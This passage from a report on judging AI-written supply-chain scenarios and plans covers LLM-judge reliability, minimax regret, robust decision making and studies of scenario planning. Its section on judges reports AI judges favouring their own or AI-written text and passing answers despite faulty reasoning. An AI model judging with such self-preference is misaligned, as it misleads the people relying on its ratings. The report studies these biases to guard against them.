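| Could each step happen? | Lists doubtful steps | Someone who knows shipping |
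| Is it new or challenging? | Suggests what to read first | The managers |

Checkable questions can still be hard for a model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes an error called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge checks only whether the final result is correct and ignores faulty reasoning behind it. Such a judge might pass a scenario because it correctly concludes that the factory survives a 12-day delay, even if the canal is both open and closed on the same day.

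In tests of probability judgement, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five models rarely committed the conjunction fallacy, with error rates between 0% and 10%. But when the researchers made the evidence for an outcome stronger or weaker, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of tests.

### How well AI judges agree with people

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had people work with language models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four questions per task, and the researchers averaged its scores over three runs. Three members of their lab rated 54 results per task on the same questions without seeing GPT-5's scores.

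| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | Expected for a fourth person | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Job message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The first two columns of correlations come from the study. The other two are calculated from the first column, assuming the raters are interchangeable. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, a fourth rater's scores should correlate with the average of the other three at √3 × *r* / √(1 + 2*r*). The scores of a judge that perfectly captured whatever the raters agree on would correlate with that average at √(3*r* / (1 + 2*r*)).

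Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, since both sets of correlations average 0.30. This comparison favors GPT-5, because it was compared with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's scores. GPT-5 did slightly better than we would expect of a fourth person on the picture task, but only about half as well on the other two tasks. With 54 results per task, the true values of the two low correlations could lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

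GPT-5 did best on the task with a fixed target, which is some reason to trust an AI judge more with contradictions than with originality. The same researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort users' messages into two kinds. Its agreement with people was fair, compared with moderate agreement among people, so AI sorting needs to be tested too.

When people disagree, even a perfect judge's ratings correlate only moderately with theirs. With three raters, the highest possible correlation on the acronyms was 0.68, and using ten would raise it to about 0.86. Adding raters doesn't help if they want different things from a scenario, as the finance director and the factory manager do. A low correlation also can't show whether the judge's ratings are wrong or just reflect a different taste.

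An older study, *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2023), used actual scenarios. It had GPT-4 play 20 experts and rate how likely 23 scenarios about future offices were. GPT-4's average ratings correlated at 0.64 with those of the 20 real experts. When the prompt named an individual expert, GPT-4's ratings correlated at only 0.11 with that person's.

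The simulated experts also agreed with each other too much. Their ratings of the same scenario had an average standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 1.13 for the real experts. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that their ratings are right, as with Ross and Ross's simulated panel.

### Borrowing from wargame umpires

Wargame umpires have spent two centuries ruling on moves that have no correct answer. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) matches eleven principles, most of them from wargaming, to weaknesses in AI judging. The principles include recording a reason for each ruling, allowing "not sure" as an answer, and having someone who didn't write the rubric audit the results.

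Epstein also proposes that anyone publishing AI-judged results add an "adjudication statement". It would list the method, the exact model and settings, the rubric, the agreement between judges, the judge's share of the final score and the results of a human audit. It would also include how many rulings each conclusion is based on and how often the judge's ruling changes when the judge is run again.

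The experiment tested how much freedom the umpire should have. In nine scripted games about an AI security incident, players attempted 378 actions. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, an umpire turned them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determined the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll received a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed to use its own judgment, it set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

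| Method | Who sets the target | Results that changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None |
| Semi-rigid | A model adjusts the rulebook's ruling | 2.9% (Claude Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | A model alone | 15.9% (Claude Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

As expected, the judge tied to a rulebook varied less. The share of results that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when one model replaced the other than when the same model ran again, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

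A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight because 24 results changed from failure to success and 16 changed the other way. If the pump maker compared only totals, it could likewise see that two judges each passed 30 of 40 scenarios and not notice that they weren't all the same ones.

There was no useful sign of which of the panel's rulings were unstable. Its members disagreed about as much on the rulings that changed as on the rest, and none of the 1,511 rulings was uncertain enough to count as "not sure". Some of the exercise's published findings were also fragile. One rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed with each of the four judges that Epstein reran. The number supporting another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, changed with only one of the four.

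The study measured whether rulings were stable, not whether they were accurate, because no human umpires ruled on the same actions. Rulings based on a bad rulebook can be stable and still be wrong. Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy, also hasn't yet tested whether ordinary scoring behaves the same way, but argues that a prompt with a rubric and a free choice of score is closest to the free method. The pump maker could try a semi-rigid version, in which a program calculates whether the warehouse runs out of stock and the judge may overrule it only with a written reason.

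### Preference for a model's own output

AI judges tend to prefer their own writing. Epstein cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and colleagues, who found that this bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

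In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge favoured AI-written stories even though nothing identified their authors. It gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

A model may score text from its own family highly because it is biased or because the text is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse the two, so a company needs human scores for the same texts. Morabito and colleagues, who had such scores, found that GPT-5 rated work made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and work made with Claude models 0.15 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

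### Length, order and labels

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models through post-training and found that post-training made them more sensitive to length and order when they judged stories. A word limit for all scenarios reduces the effect of length, and swapping the order of the scenarios reduces the effect of order.

Labels showing who wrote an answer, or when, can also sway an AI judge. Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached made-up sources and dates to answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured "new" answers over "old" ones. They also favoured answers labelled "expert" most, followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". The pump maker should therefore remove authors' names and dates of writing before the judge sees the scenarios.

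### Optimism

Cho and Koshiyama's main score can't show that 14 of 16 models are optimistic, as they report. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail, then added the two percentages and subtracted 100. The 14 models scored between about +4 and +17, so their two estimates totaled more than 100%. Success and failure count equally in that total, so the score doesn't show which one a model overestimated. A model that gave success 70% and failure 15% would score −15 and count as pessimistic.

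The paired questions are still a good consistency check. The pump maker can ask how likely the factory is to keep running in a given situation and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to stop. If the two answers add up to 115% instead of 100%, there is little reason to trust either.

Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to be lenient. Only one of its 420 ratings was "very unlikely", while the human experts gave that rating 41 times. A judge this lenient would let too many implausible scenarios through.

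### How a taste for the typical rewards repetition

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier studies in which AI judges favored predictable text more than people did. Their own experiment tested whether post-training strengthens this preference. When they asked models which of two stories was better, no model's measured preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data are consistent with a true increase of about five points. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

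Even a slight preference for one type of scenario can exclude all the others from a selection. Suppose the pump maker's 20 drafts, 14 of them calm, are equally good. If the judge adds 0.2 points to the calm drafts because they sound familiar, and its scores are otherwise exact, the top four are all calm. The effective number of types falls from 2.56 in the pool to 1 in the selection. The company can avoid this by sorting the drafts into types first and having the judge compare only drafts of the same type.

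### Calibrating the judge

Before using an AI judge, the company should check whether the model interprets the question correctly. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested models by pairing stories with copies whose words they had scrambled. Every model passed when asked which text was "better", but every post-trained model failed when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Current leading models would probably do much better, but the test is still worth running because it takes only minutes.

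The pump maker could then calibrate its judge in four steps:

1. **Use a human-rated sample.** Seven people rate 40 scenarios that nobody used to write the judge's prompt. The company compares each person's scores with the average of the other six, then compares the judge's scores with the same averages. If the judge does much worse than most of the people on a criterion, people should score that criterion.
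2. **Plant contradictions.** Someone copies 20 sound scenarios and adds one error to each copy, such as a factory that runs out of motors after a 12-day delay. The judge checks all 40 in random order.
3. **Plant duplicates.** Someone rewrites a few scenarios in new words without changing the events, and makes other copies in which only the delay changes, from six days to 22. The judge should group the first kind with the originals and separate the second. If it scores whole sets, replacing one scenario with a reworded copy of another should lower the score.
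4. **Use a different model family.** The judge should come from a developer whose models wrote none of the drafts. This reduces favouritism but may not remove it, because *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

Suppose the judge catches 18 of the 20 planted contradictions and wrongly flags three of the 20 sound scenarios. In a pool of 100 drafts, ten of which contradict themselves, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 90. Most of the flagged drafts would be sound, so a reviewer has to check each one before rejecting it. She would have about 23 drafts to check instead of 100, but the judge would miss about one contradiction. Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, so she should also read a few of the drafts that passed.

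The company should run the whole test twice to see how often the judge's verdicts change, and repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

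## Calculating whether scenarios would change a decision, and stress-testing plans

Before testing scenarios with real managers, the pump maker can use a table of options and outcomes to estimate whether the scenarios would improve its choice.

### Regret in the pump maker's decision

Suppose management has three options for next year: keep one route and 20,000 motors, pay for a second supply route, or build a much larger stockpile. The table gives an invented profit for each option in four scenarios, in units of €100,000, with regrets in brackets. The long closure lasts for months and is worse than "Wait, then divert", so even the larger stockpile runs out.

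| | Calm | Short closure | Long closure | Demand slump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −8 (12) | 3 (0) | 12 |
| Diversify routes | 7 (3) | 6 (1) | 4 (0) | 1 (2) | **3** |
| Stockpile | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | −2 (6) | −3 (6) | 6 |

*Regret* is how much less the chosen option earns than the best option in the scenario that occurs. In a long closure the best option is diversifying, which earns 4, so a company that stayed put would have a regret of 4 − (−8) = 12. Under the *minimax regret* rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage, the company chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, which here is diversifying.

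The worst-outcome rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can let a small difference in one terrible scenario decide the choice, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose we add a world recession in which the three options earn −20, −21 and −22. The worst-outcome rule would now choose to stay put, because of a one-point difference in a year that is terrible whatever the company does. Minimax regret would still pick diversifying, because the regrets in that scenario are only 0, 1 and 2. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) also describes the worst-outcome rule as often too conservative. When Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, minimax regret led to average costs about 4% lower.

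### What each scenario adds

The choice depends on which scenarios management considers. This table shows each option's largest regret as the set of scenarios grows.

| Scenarios in the set | Stay put | Diversify | Stockpile | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, short closure | 3 | 3 | 2 | Stockpile |
| The same, plus long closure | 12 | 3 | 6 | Diversify |
| The same, plus demand slump | 12 | 3 | 6 | Diversify |

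Adding the long closure changes the choice, and then adding the slump changes nothing, although the slump is the odd one out and has nothing to do with ships. A diversity measure would probably rank the slump above the long closure. If the two closures had a cosine similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs had zero, adding the slump to the first two scenarios would raise the Vendi score from 2 to 3, while adding the long closure would raise it only to 2.3. So a set can become more diverse without becoming more useful, and a scenario that looks like a near-duplicate may be the one that changes the decision.

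The slump can still be useful, because a scenario's contribution depends on which others are already in the set. If the company adds the slump to the calm year and the short closure before adding the long closure, the slump raises stockpiling's largest regret to 6 and leaves the other two options tied at 3. That is a reason not to stockpile, but the long closure provides the same reason, so the company needs only one of the two scenarios for that purpose.

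A scenario in which every option does equally badly contributes nothing by this measure, because all the regrets are zero. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies, cites research suggesting that managers may also reject scenarios that identify threats with no viable response. I still wouldn't delete such a scenario automatically, because it might prompt someone to think of a new option.

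### Turning this into measures

The easiest measure is how often the preferred option changes when a scenario is removed. In the full set of four, diversifying stays in first place if the calm year, the short closure or the slump is removed. It ties with staying put if the long closure is removed, so one removal in four matters. It is better to remove whole types than single drafts, because if the set held two versions of the long closure, removing only one would change nothing and the most important scenario would look useless.

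A high rate of change can also mean that the decision is unstable. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three possible projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes which projects the rule selects. All five scenarios matter, but a decision this sensitive could easily change again if a sixth were added.

The second measure is the regret avoided. The company chooses an option using each set, then looks up that option's largest regret in a wider pool of scenarios. In the pool of four, the two-scenario set leads to stockpiling, with a largest regret of €600,000, and the set with the long closure leads to diversifying, with a largest regret of €300,000. The better set therefore cuts the largest regret by €300,000, or by €900,000 compared with the present policy of staying put. In a calm year, however, diversifying earns €100,000 less than stockpiling. A comparison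 of a model's set with a planner's should use the same pool for both and include scenarios that neither side wrote.

If management accepts probabilities, it can also calculate the *value of information*, the amount it could expect to gain by learning something before choosing. Say the four scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The expected profits are 6.3 for staying put, 5.9 for diversifying and 5.7 for stockpiling. A company that always knew the scenario in advance would average 8.1, so the most it should pay for a perfect forecast is the difference of 1.8, or €180,000. This also equals the expected regret of staying put, by an identity that Anderson and Zachary use.

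The same calculation works for partial knowledge. Learning only whether there will be a long closure is worth 1.2, but learning only whether there will be a slump is worth nothing, because staying put is at least as good as the alternatives whether or not a slump comes. A company with these probabilities should therefore research the canal rather than the pump market.

Staying put has the best average result here, while diversifying is the minimax regret choice. Diversifying is €40,000 a year worse on average, which management could think of as an insurance premium. If the other three scenarios keep their relative odds, diversifying becomes the best option on average once the probability of the long closure exceeds about 13%. It is much easier to debate whether the probability is above that threshold than to agree on an exact figure. Two managers who put it at 15% and 40% can both support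 diversifying.

### How the rule can mislead

Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can still change which option the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes selling the warehouse, which would earn 15 in a calm year, 0 in a short closure, −12 in a long one and 3 in a slump. Its largest regret is 16, so the rule rejects it. But it also raises the best possible result in a calm year from 10 to 15. This increases the largest regret of diversifying to 8 and that of stockpiling to 7, so the rule now selects stockpiling.

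Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, anyone who favours it can make it win overall by inventing a rival option. They worry about firms gaming public tenders, and suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best, because the median is harder to manipulate. The pump maker could simply agree on the list of options before anybody fills in the numbers, and leave out those it would never accept.

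The rule is also very sensitive to extreme scenarios. In 2015, Britain's electricity system operator used it to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Across 19 scenarios, it weighed the cost of new capacity, £49,000 per megawatt, against the cost of power cuts, £17,000 for each megawatt-hour not supplied. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as they didn't become more extreme. Under fairly general conditions, two scenarios are enough to determine any choice of a single amount, such as the number of motors in a reserve. Planners who use the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities therefore have to argue about which extremes to include. If a language model supplies the scenarios, one implausible scenario could determine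 the size of the reserve, so planners need to check plausibility before applying the rule.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) report a more reassuring result in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*. They tested 4,611 plans for limiting pollution in an imaginary lake, using 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios and a range of decision rules. Changing the scenarios often changed a plan's score by more than 10% but mostly left the ranking of the plans unchanged. I doubt this applies to a set of four scenarios generated by a model, because all their sets drew on the same ranges of the same five variables, and a small set can miss an entire type of event. They also mention an airport study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of demand, but lost to it when the range was wide.

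### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

So far the scenarios came first and the options were tested against them. *Robust decision making* runs the other way. It starts with a plan and uses a computer model to look for futures in which the plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved agree on goals, options and uncertainties.
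2. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. A statistical search finds the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. This step is *scenario discovery*.
4. The group weighs up changes to the plan and, if necessary, starts again.

The main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and ignored climate change. Analysts at RAND, which developed the method, tested the plan in 200 cases up to 2030. They counted a case as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

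The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Six factors varied, but high costs came from a combination of three: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. If any of the three is missing, the plan should do reasonably well. The agency then considered an adaptive version that started with the same actions but compared supply and demand every five years and responded if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The version the agency chose, which also recycled more water and stored more for dry years, cut them to 25.

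Nobody knew how likely the cases were, so the 120 failures don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. Lempert and colleagues are also describing their own method's successes. But the result is more useful than a typical scenario set, because the agency learns from it what to watch for.

The pump maker could do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. The factory stops if the delay in days multiplied by the number of motors used per day exceeds the reserve of 20,000 motors.

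| Motors used per day | 6 days late | 12 days | 18 days | 22 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | runs | runs | runs | runs | stops |
| 1,000 | runs | runs | runs | stops | stops |
| 1,200 | runs | runs | stops | stops | stops |

The description "at least 22 days late" covers five of the six cases in which the factory stops, and one in which it doesn't. The two things to check about any scenario found this way are how many of the failures it includes and how many successes it includes by mistake. Lempert and colleagues don't give either figure for the water plan.

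The description misses one stoppage, an 18-day delay in a busy year, which none of the pump maker's written scenarios contains. A language model could now write the story of how it happens. But the search finds only what the analyst varies, so a table without the 18-day column would have missed this case. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) also warns that thin sampling can make the resulting scenarios statistically weak.

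Analysts also apply minimax regret to very large models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of a model of the climate and the economy, because experts disagree about which version is right.

### Stress-testing a contingency plan

The same approach works for a plan that a language model has written. In the pump maker's plan from earlier, the purchasing manager orders 5,000 motors by air if the canal stays closed for three days. The model wrote this plan for the first scenario below and was not given the other four.

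| Scenario | Does the trigger work? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canal closed, ship 22 days late | Yes | The air shipment covers the shortage of 2,000 |
| Canal closed for 4 days, ship 6 days late | False alarm | The company pays for air freight it doesn't need |
| Dock strike, ship 24 days late | No, the canal is open | The factory stops for 4 days |
| Canal closed, ship 28 days late | Yes | 8,000 motors short, so the factory stops for 3 days |
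| Canal closed, ship 22 days late, air freight booked up | Yes | The motors arrive on day 21, and the factory stops for 1 day |

The factory stops in three of the four new scenarios, even though the plan reads well and has a trigger, an action and a budget. In the third scenario the trigger is bad, in the fourth there are too few resources, and in the fifth the action can't be done in time. A better plan would start whenever a delivery is likely to be more than 15 days late, for any reason, and order enough motors for the expected shortage plus three days. That plan would work in the second, third and fourth scenarios. The fifth also needs an agreement with an air freight company in advance. Because the company used these scenarios to repair the plan, it needs new ones to test it again.

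The test scenarios shouldn't come from the model that wrote the plan, because it would probably overlook the same things again. They should also leave out some facts or include contradictory ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WARBENCH*, which tested nine models on tactical decisions in 136 situations from real wars. They removed between 20% and 80% of the information or added conflicting reports, and the models did much worse when information was missing. They excluded any situation that a model seemed to remember from its training. For the pump maker, a good test might have the shipping company and the port give different arrival dates.

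Plans written by people also fail such tests. *Hospital Resource Planning for Mass Casualty Incidents* simulated a hospital in Vienna and found that, without major changes to its staff and structure, the hospital could not treat the number of patients in the regional disaster plan within a reasonable time. Checking whether the plan had all its sections would not have revealed this problem.

### What studies of AI-written plans have measured

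Few researchers have tested AI-written contingency plans, and those who have mostly used checklists. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes response plans for disease outbreaks. It identifies the type of disease in a short report, looks up the official measures and their triggers, and lists tasks, each with a responsible party and a deadline. In the test, 25 public health professionals planned responses to outbreak scenarios, either with the system or in their usual way. The 16 scenarios covered eight diseases. Three experts then scored each plan by what share of the actions required by national guidelines it included.

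| | Manual plan | System, first draft | System, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions included | 68.7% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Time in minutes | 24.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

This is a real gain, particularly in speed. (The 1.5 minutes presumably covers only the second round, which would make the total 3.3 minutes, still 87% less than the manual time.) But the system had the official guidelines for these eight diseases in its database, and the checklist came from national guidelines, while the people had to rely on memory and document searches. So the study largely shows that a program looks things up faster and more completely than a person does. The second draft also benefited from simulated expert feedback.

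The score counts only the required actions that are present, so a wrong action isn't penalized, and a missing phone call lowers the score as much as a missing quarantine. The score also doesn't account for whether the district has enough staff. Because the test included no disease beyond the eight in the database, we can't tell how well the system would work in an outbreak the database doesn't cover, which is when planners would need the most help.

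Omissions can be dangerous even when an answer is broadly right. *ChEmREF* (2025) compared models' advice on chemical emergencies with the official guidebook for American first responders. An AI judge scored the advice, and its scores broadly agreed with a first responder's ratings of sample answers. According to the paper, a score of 52.7% could mean that a model identifies the need for protective equipment but leaves out gloves or eye protection.

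*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) gives another reason to distrust checklists. It compared 261 AI-written situation reports on five disasters with 121 by humanitarian organisations. Using a checklist of 15 kinds of information, one AI judge gave the best AI setup for Cyclone Idai a score of 0.827 and the human reports 0.821. Yet in the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day, mostly because the models were working from tweets, which contained few of those figures. A contingency plan can likewise have a section headed "Resources" that contains no usable numbers.

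Plans also need a safety check, because a feasible plan can still be dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on planning tasks for robots. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for 28.7%. For the pump maker, a plan that keeps the factory running by skipping the safety inspection of new motors would pass every test in the table above. The judge has to write down what a plan must never do, as well as what it should achieve.

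*RESPONSE* (2025) goes a little further than a checklist by having GPT-4o score crisis advice from 1 to 5 on its use of resources, its fit with the time and place, and its effect on the people involved. The scores correlated at 0.82 with the judgements of human evaluators, but the evaluators were educated members of the public with only basic knowledge of disasters. None of these studies shows what happens when people carry out the plans or follow the advice.

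### The payoffs are judgements too

The regret table depends entirely on numbers that somebody made up. A finance director who dislikes holding stock can score stockpiling at −5 in a slump, and a consultant selling a second route can score diversifying generously. This is the strongest objection to the approach, because calculating with guesses can make them look like measurements.

One reply is to calculate how wrong the numbers would have to be to change the decision. Staying put ties with diversifying only if its result in a long closure reaches 1 instead of −8, an error of €900,000, and it wins only if that result is above 7. The cost of the second route matters more, because if it is €300,000 a year higher than management assumed, diversifying and stockpiling tie with a largest regret of 6. That cost is the most important guess, and the company can replace it with a fact by asking a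 carrier for a quote. The earlier choice of stockpiling, based on two scenarios, deserves much less trust because it won by only one point.

Another reply is to run the calculation separately with each person's numbers. If the finance director's table and the factory manager's both favour diversifying, their disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. If the tables favour different choices, the two can at least see which cell they disagree about.

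Lempert and colleagues describe a case where changing one assumption turned a policy's estimated cost into a saving. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Its budget office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions and found that the likelihood of a large attack and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured mattered most. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

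These replies deal with doubtful numbers but not with missing options or scenarios. If nobody thinks of renting motors from a competitor, or of the supplier going bankrupt, varying the payoffs won't reveal the omission. Using the same language model to write the scenarios and fill in the payoffs adds another risk, because a model that underestimates long closures may both leave them out and understate the harm they cause. People who know the business should fill in the table, without knowing who wrote which scenario and before they see which option comes out best.

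## Testing whether people decide better with scenarios

A regret table shows what a sensible manager could gain from a scenario. Real managers may ignore it, disbelieve it or draw the wrong conclusion, so the claim that scenarios improve decisions has to be tested on people. When the pump maker's purchasing manager reads a set, researchers could look for any of these results, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

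1. She says the scenarios were useful.
2. She and her colleagues discuss ideas that are new to them.
3. Her beliefs change, or she becomes more or less sure of them.
4. She chooses differently, for example a reserve of 25,000 motors instead of 20,000.
5. She chooses better, so that her choice costs the company less across the situations that could follow.

Any of these can happen without the next. A scenario about hackers seizing a container ship might start a lively discussion but leave the reserve at 20,000, and a frightening one about a two-year closure might make her order far too many motors.

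Reviewers have not found much evidence near the top of this ladder. In a 2009 review for the European Environment Agency, RAND researchers found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) reviewed 137 articles in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* and were similarly unimpressed. They found only two studies of company performance. One linked scenario use to higher profits in two British industries, but stronger firms may be more likely to use scenarios, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

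The studies are also hard to combine because two studies of "scenario planning" may have tested quite different activities. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) cites a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette on the field's "methodological chaos".

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Planners hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students estimate quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each estimate. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. He argues that one bias counteracts another, because detailed stories make unlikely outcomes seem more likely and so widen ranges that were too narrow. However, he had no control group, so some of the widening might have come from answering the same questions twice.

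In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people no scenario, one scenario or two, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their subjects better. The studies also measured confidence differently. Schoemaker looked at the width of the ranges people gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main finding is about how confident people said they were. A manager could widen her estimate of a delay from 5–10 days to 5–25 days and feel surer that she was right.

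When Phadnis and colleagues tested transport experts, average confidence was almost the same before the scenarios (0.811) and after them (0.814). But 70% of the individual judgements had changed. Some became more confident, some became less confident, and some switched between yes and no.

None of these results shows an improvement, because more doubt only helps people who were overconfident. Suppose the purchasing manager gives ranges that should contain the actual delay 90% of the time. Wider ranges would help if half the delays fall outside them, but if 90% already fall inside, wider ranges would only lead her to buy motors she doesn't need.

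Showing people opposite scenarios can also backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people made forecasts assuming a given scenario would hold. Seeing a second, opposite scenario made their forecasts more extreme and increased their confidence in them, although it should have made no difference.

### Do people choose differently?

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport planners. The participants, many of them company heads or senior managers, advised on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on the investments with poker chips. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios.

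In the seaport workshop, experts tended to become more favourable towards investments that suited their scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments that a group had voted useful, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. The scenario may have persuaded them, but the same people cast the votes after an open discussion, so some may have been following their colleagues.

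The third workshop offered four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. Before the scenarios, 65% of answers favoured specific projects, and afterwards 50% did. This is one of the few results from real experts about real decisions, but there was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, but the significance test treated them as independent. Flexibility also has drawbacks, so the experts who switched didn't necessarily choose better.

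*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment that compared scenario planning with traditional planning tools, using 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a reserve that "keeps the factory running on 98% of days" sounds better than one that "leaves it idle for a week a year", though the two are about the same. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

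In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) had participants use a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several conflicting goals. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures.

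Whether those choices were better depends on how you score them. The project's original plan, published by the Center for Climate Systems Research at Columbia University, was to count how often people found the successful strategy, or "right" decision. But if good probabilities are available, the right strategy may be the one with the best average result, even if it does badly in a rare bad year. Lempert has spent years developing methods for finding robust strategies, so it isn't surprising that robust choices score well in the study.

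### Do people choose better?

Two laboratory studies scored choices against a known best answer, and they point in opposite directions.

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which the old strategy stopped working. Players who first imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise was less helpful for players who had been very successful with the old strategy and so had the most reason to keep it.

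In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that scenarios did harm. They gave 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and divided a limited production capacity among the products. Two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

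| Information | Students | Average forecast error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software, graphs only | – | 10.7 |

The students with scenarios also made production decisions that were further from the best possible ones, and they were just as overconfident as the others. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If last week's sales were above average, the optimistic scenario seemed right and they discounted the pessimistic one. They then gave too much weight to a random fluctuation.

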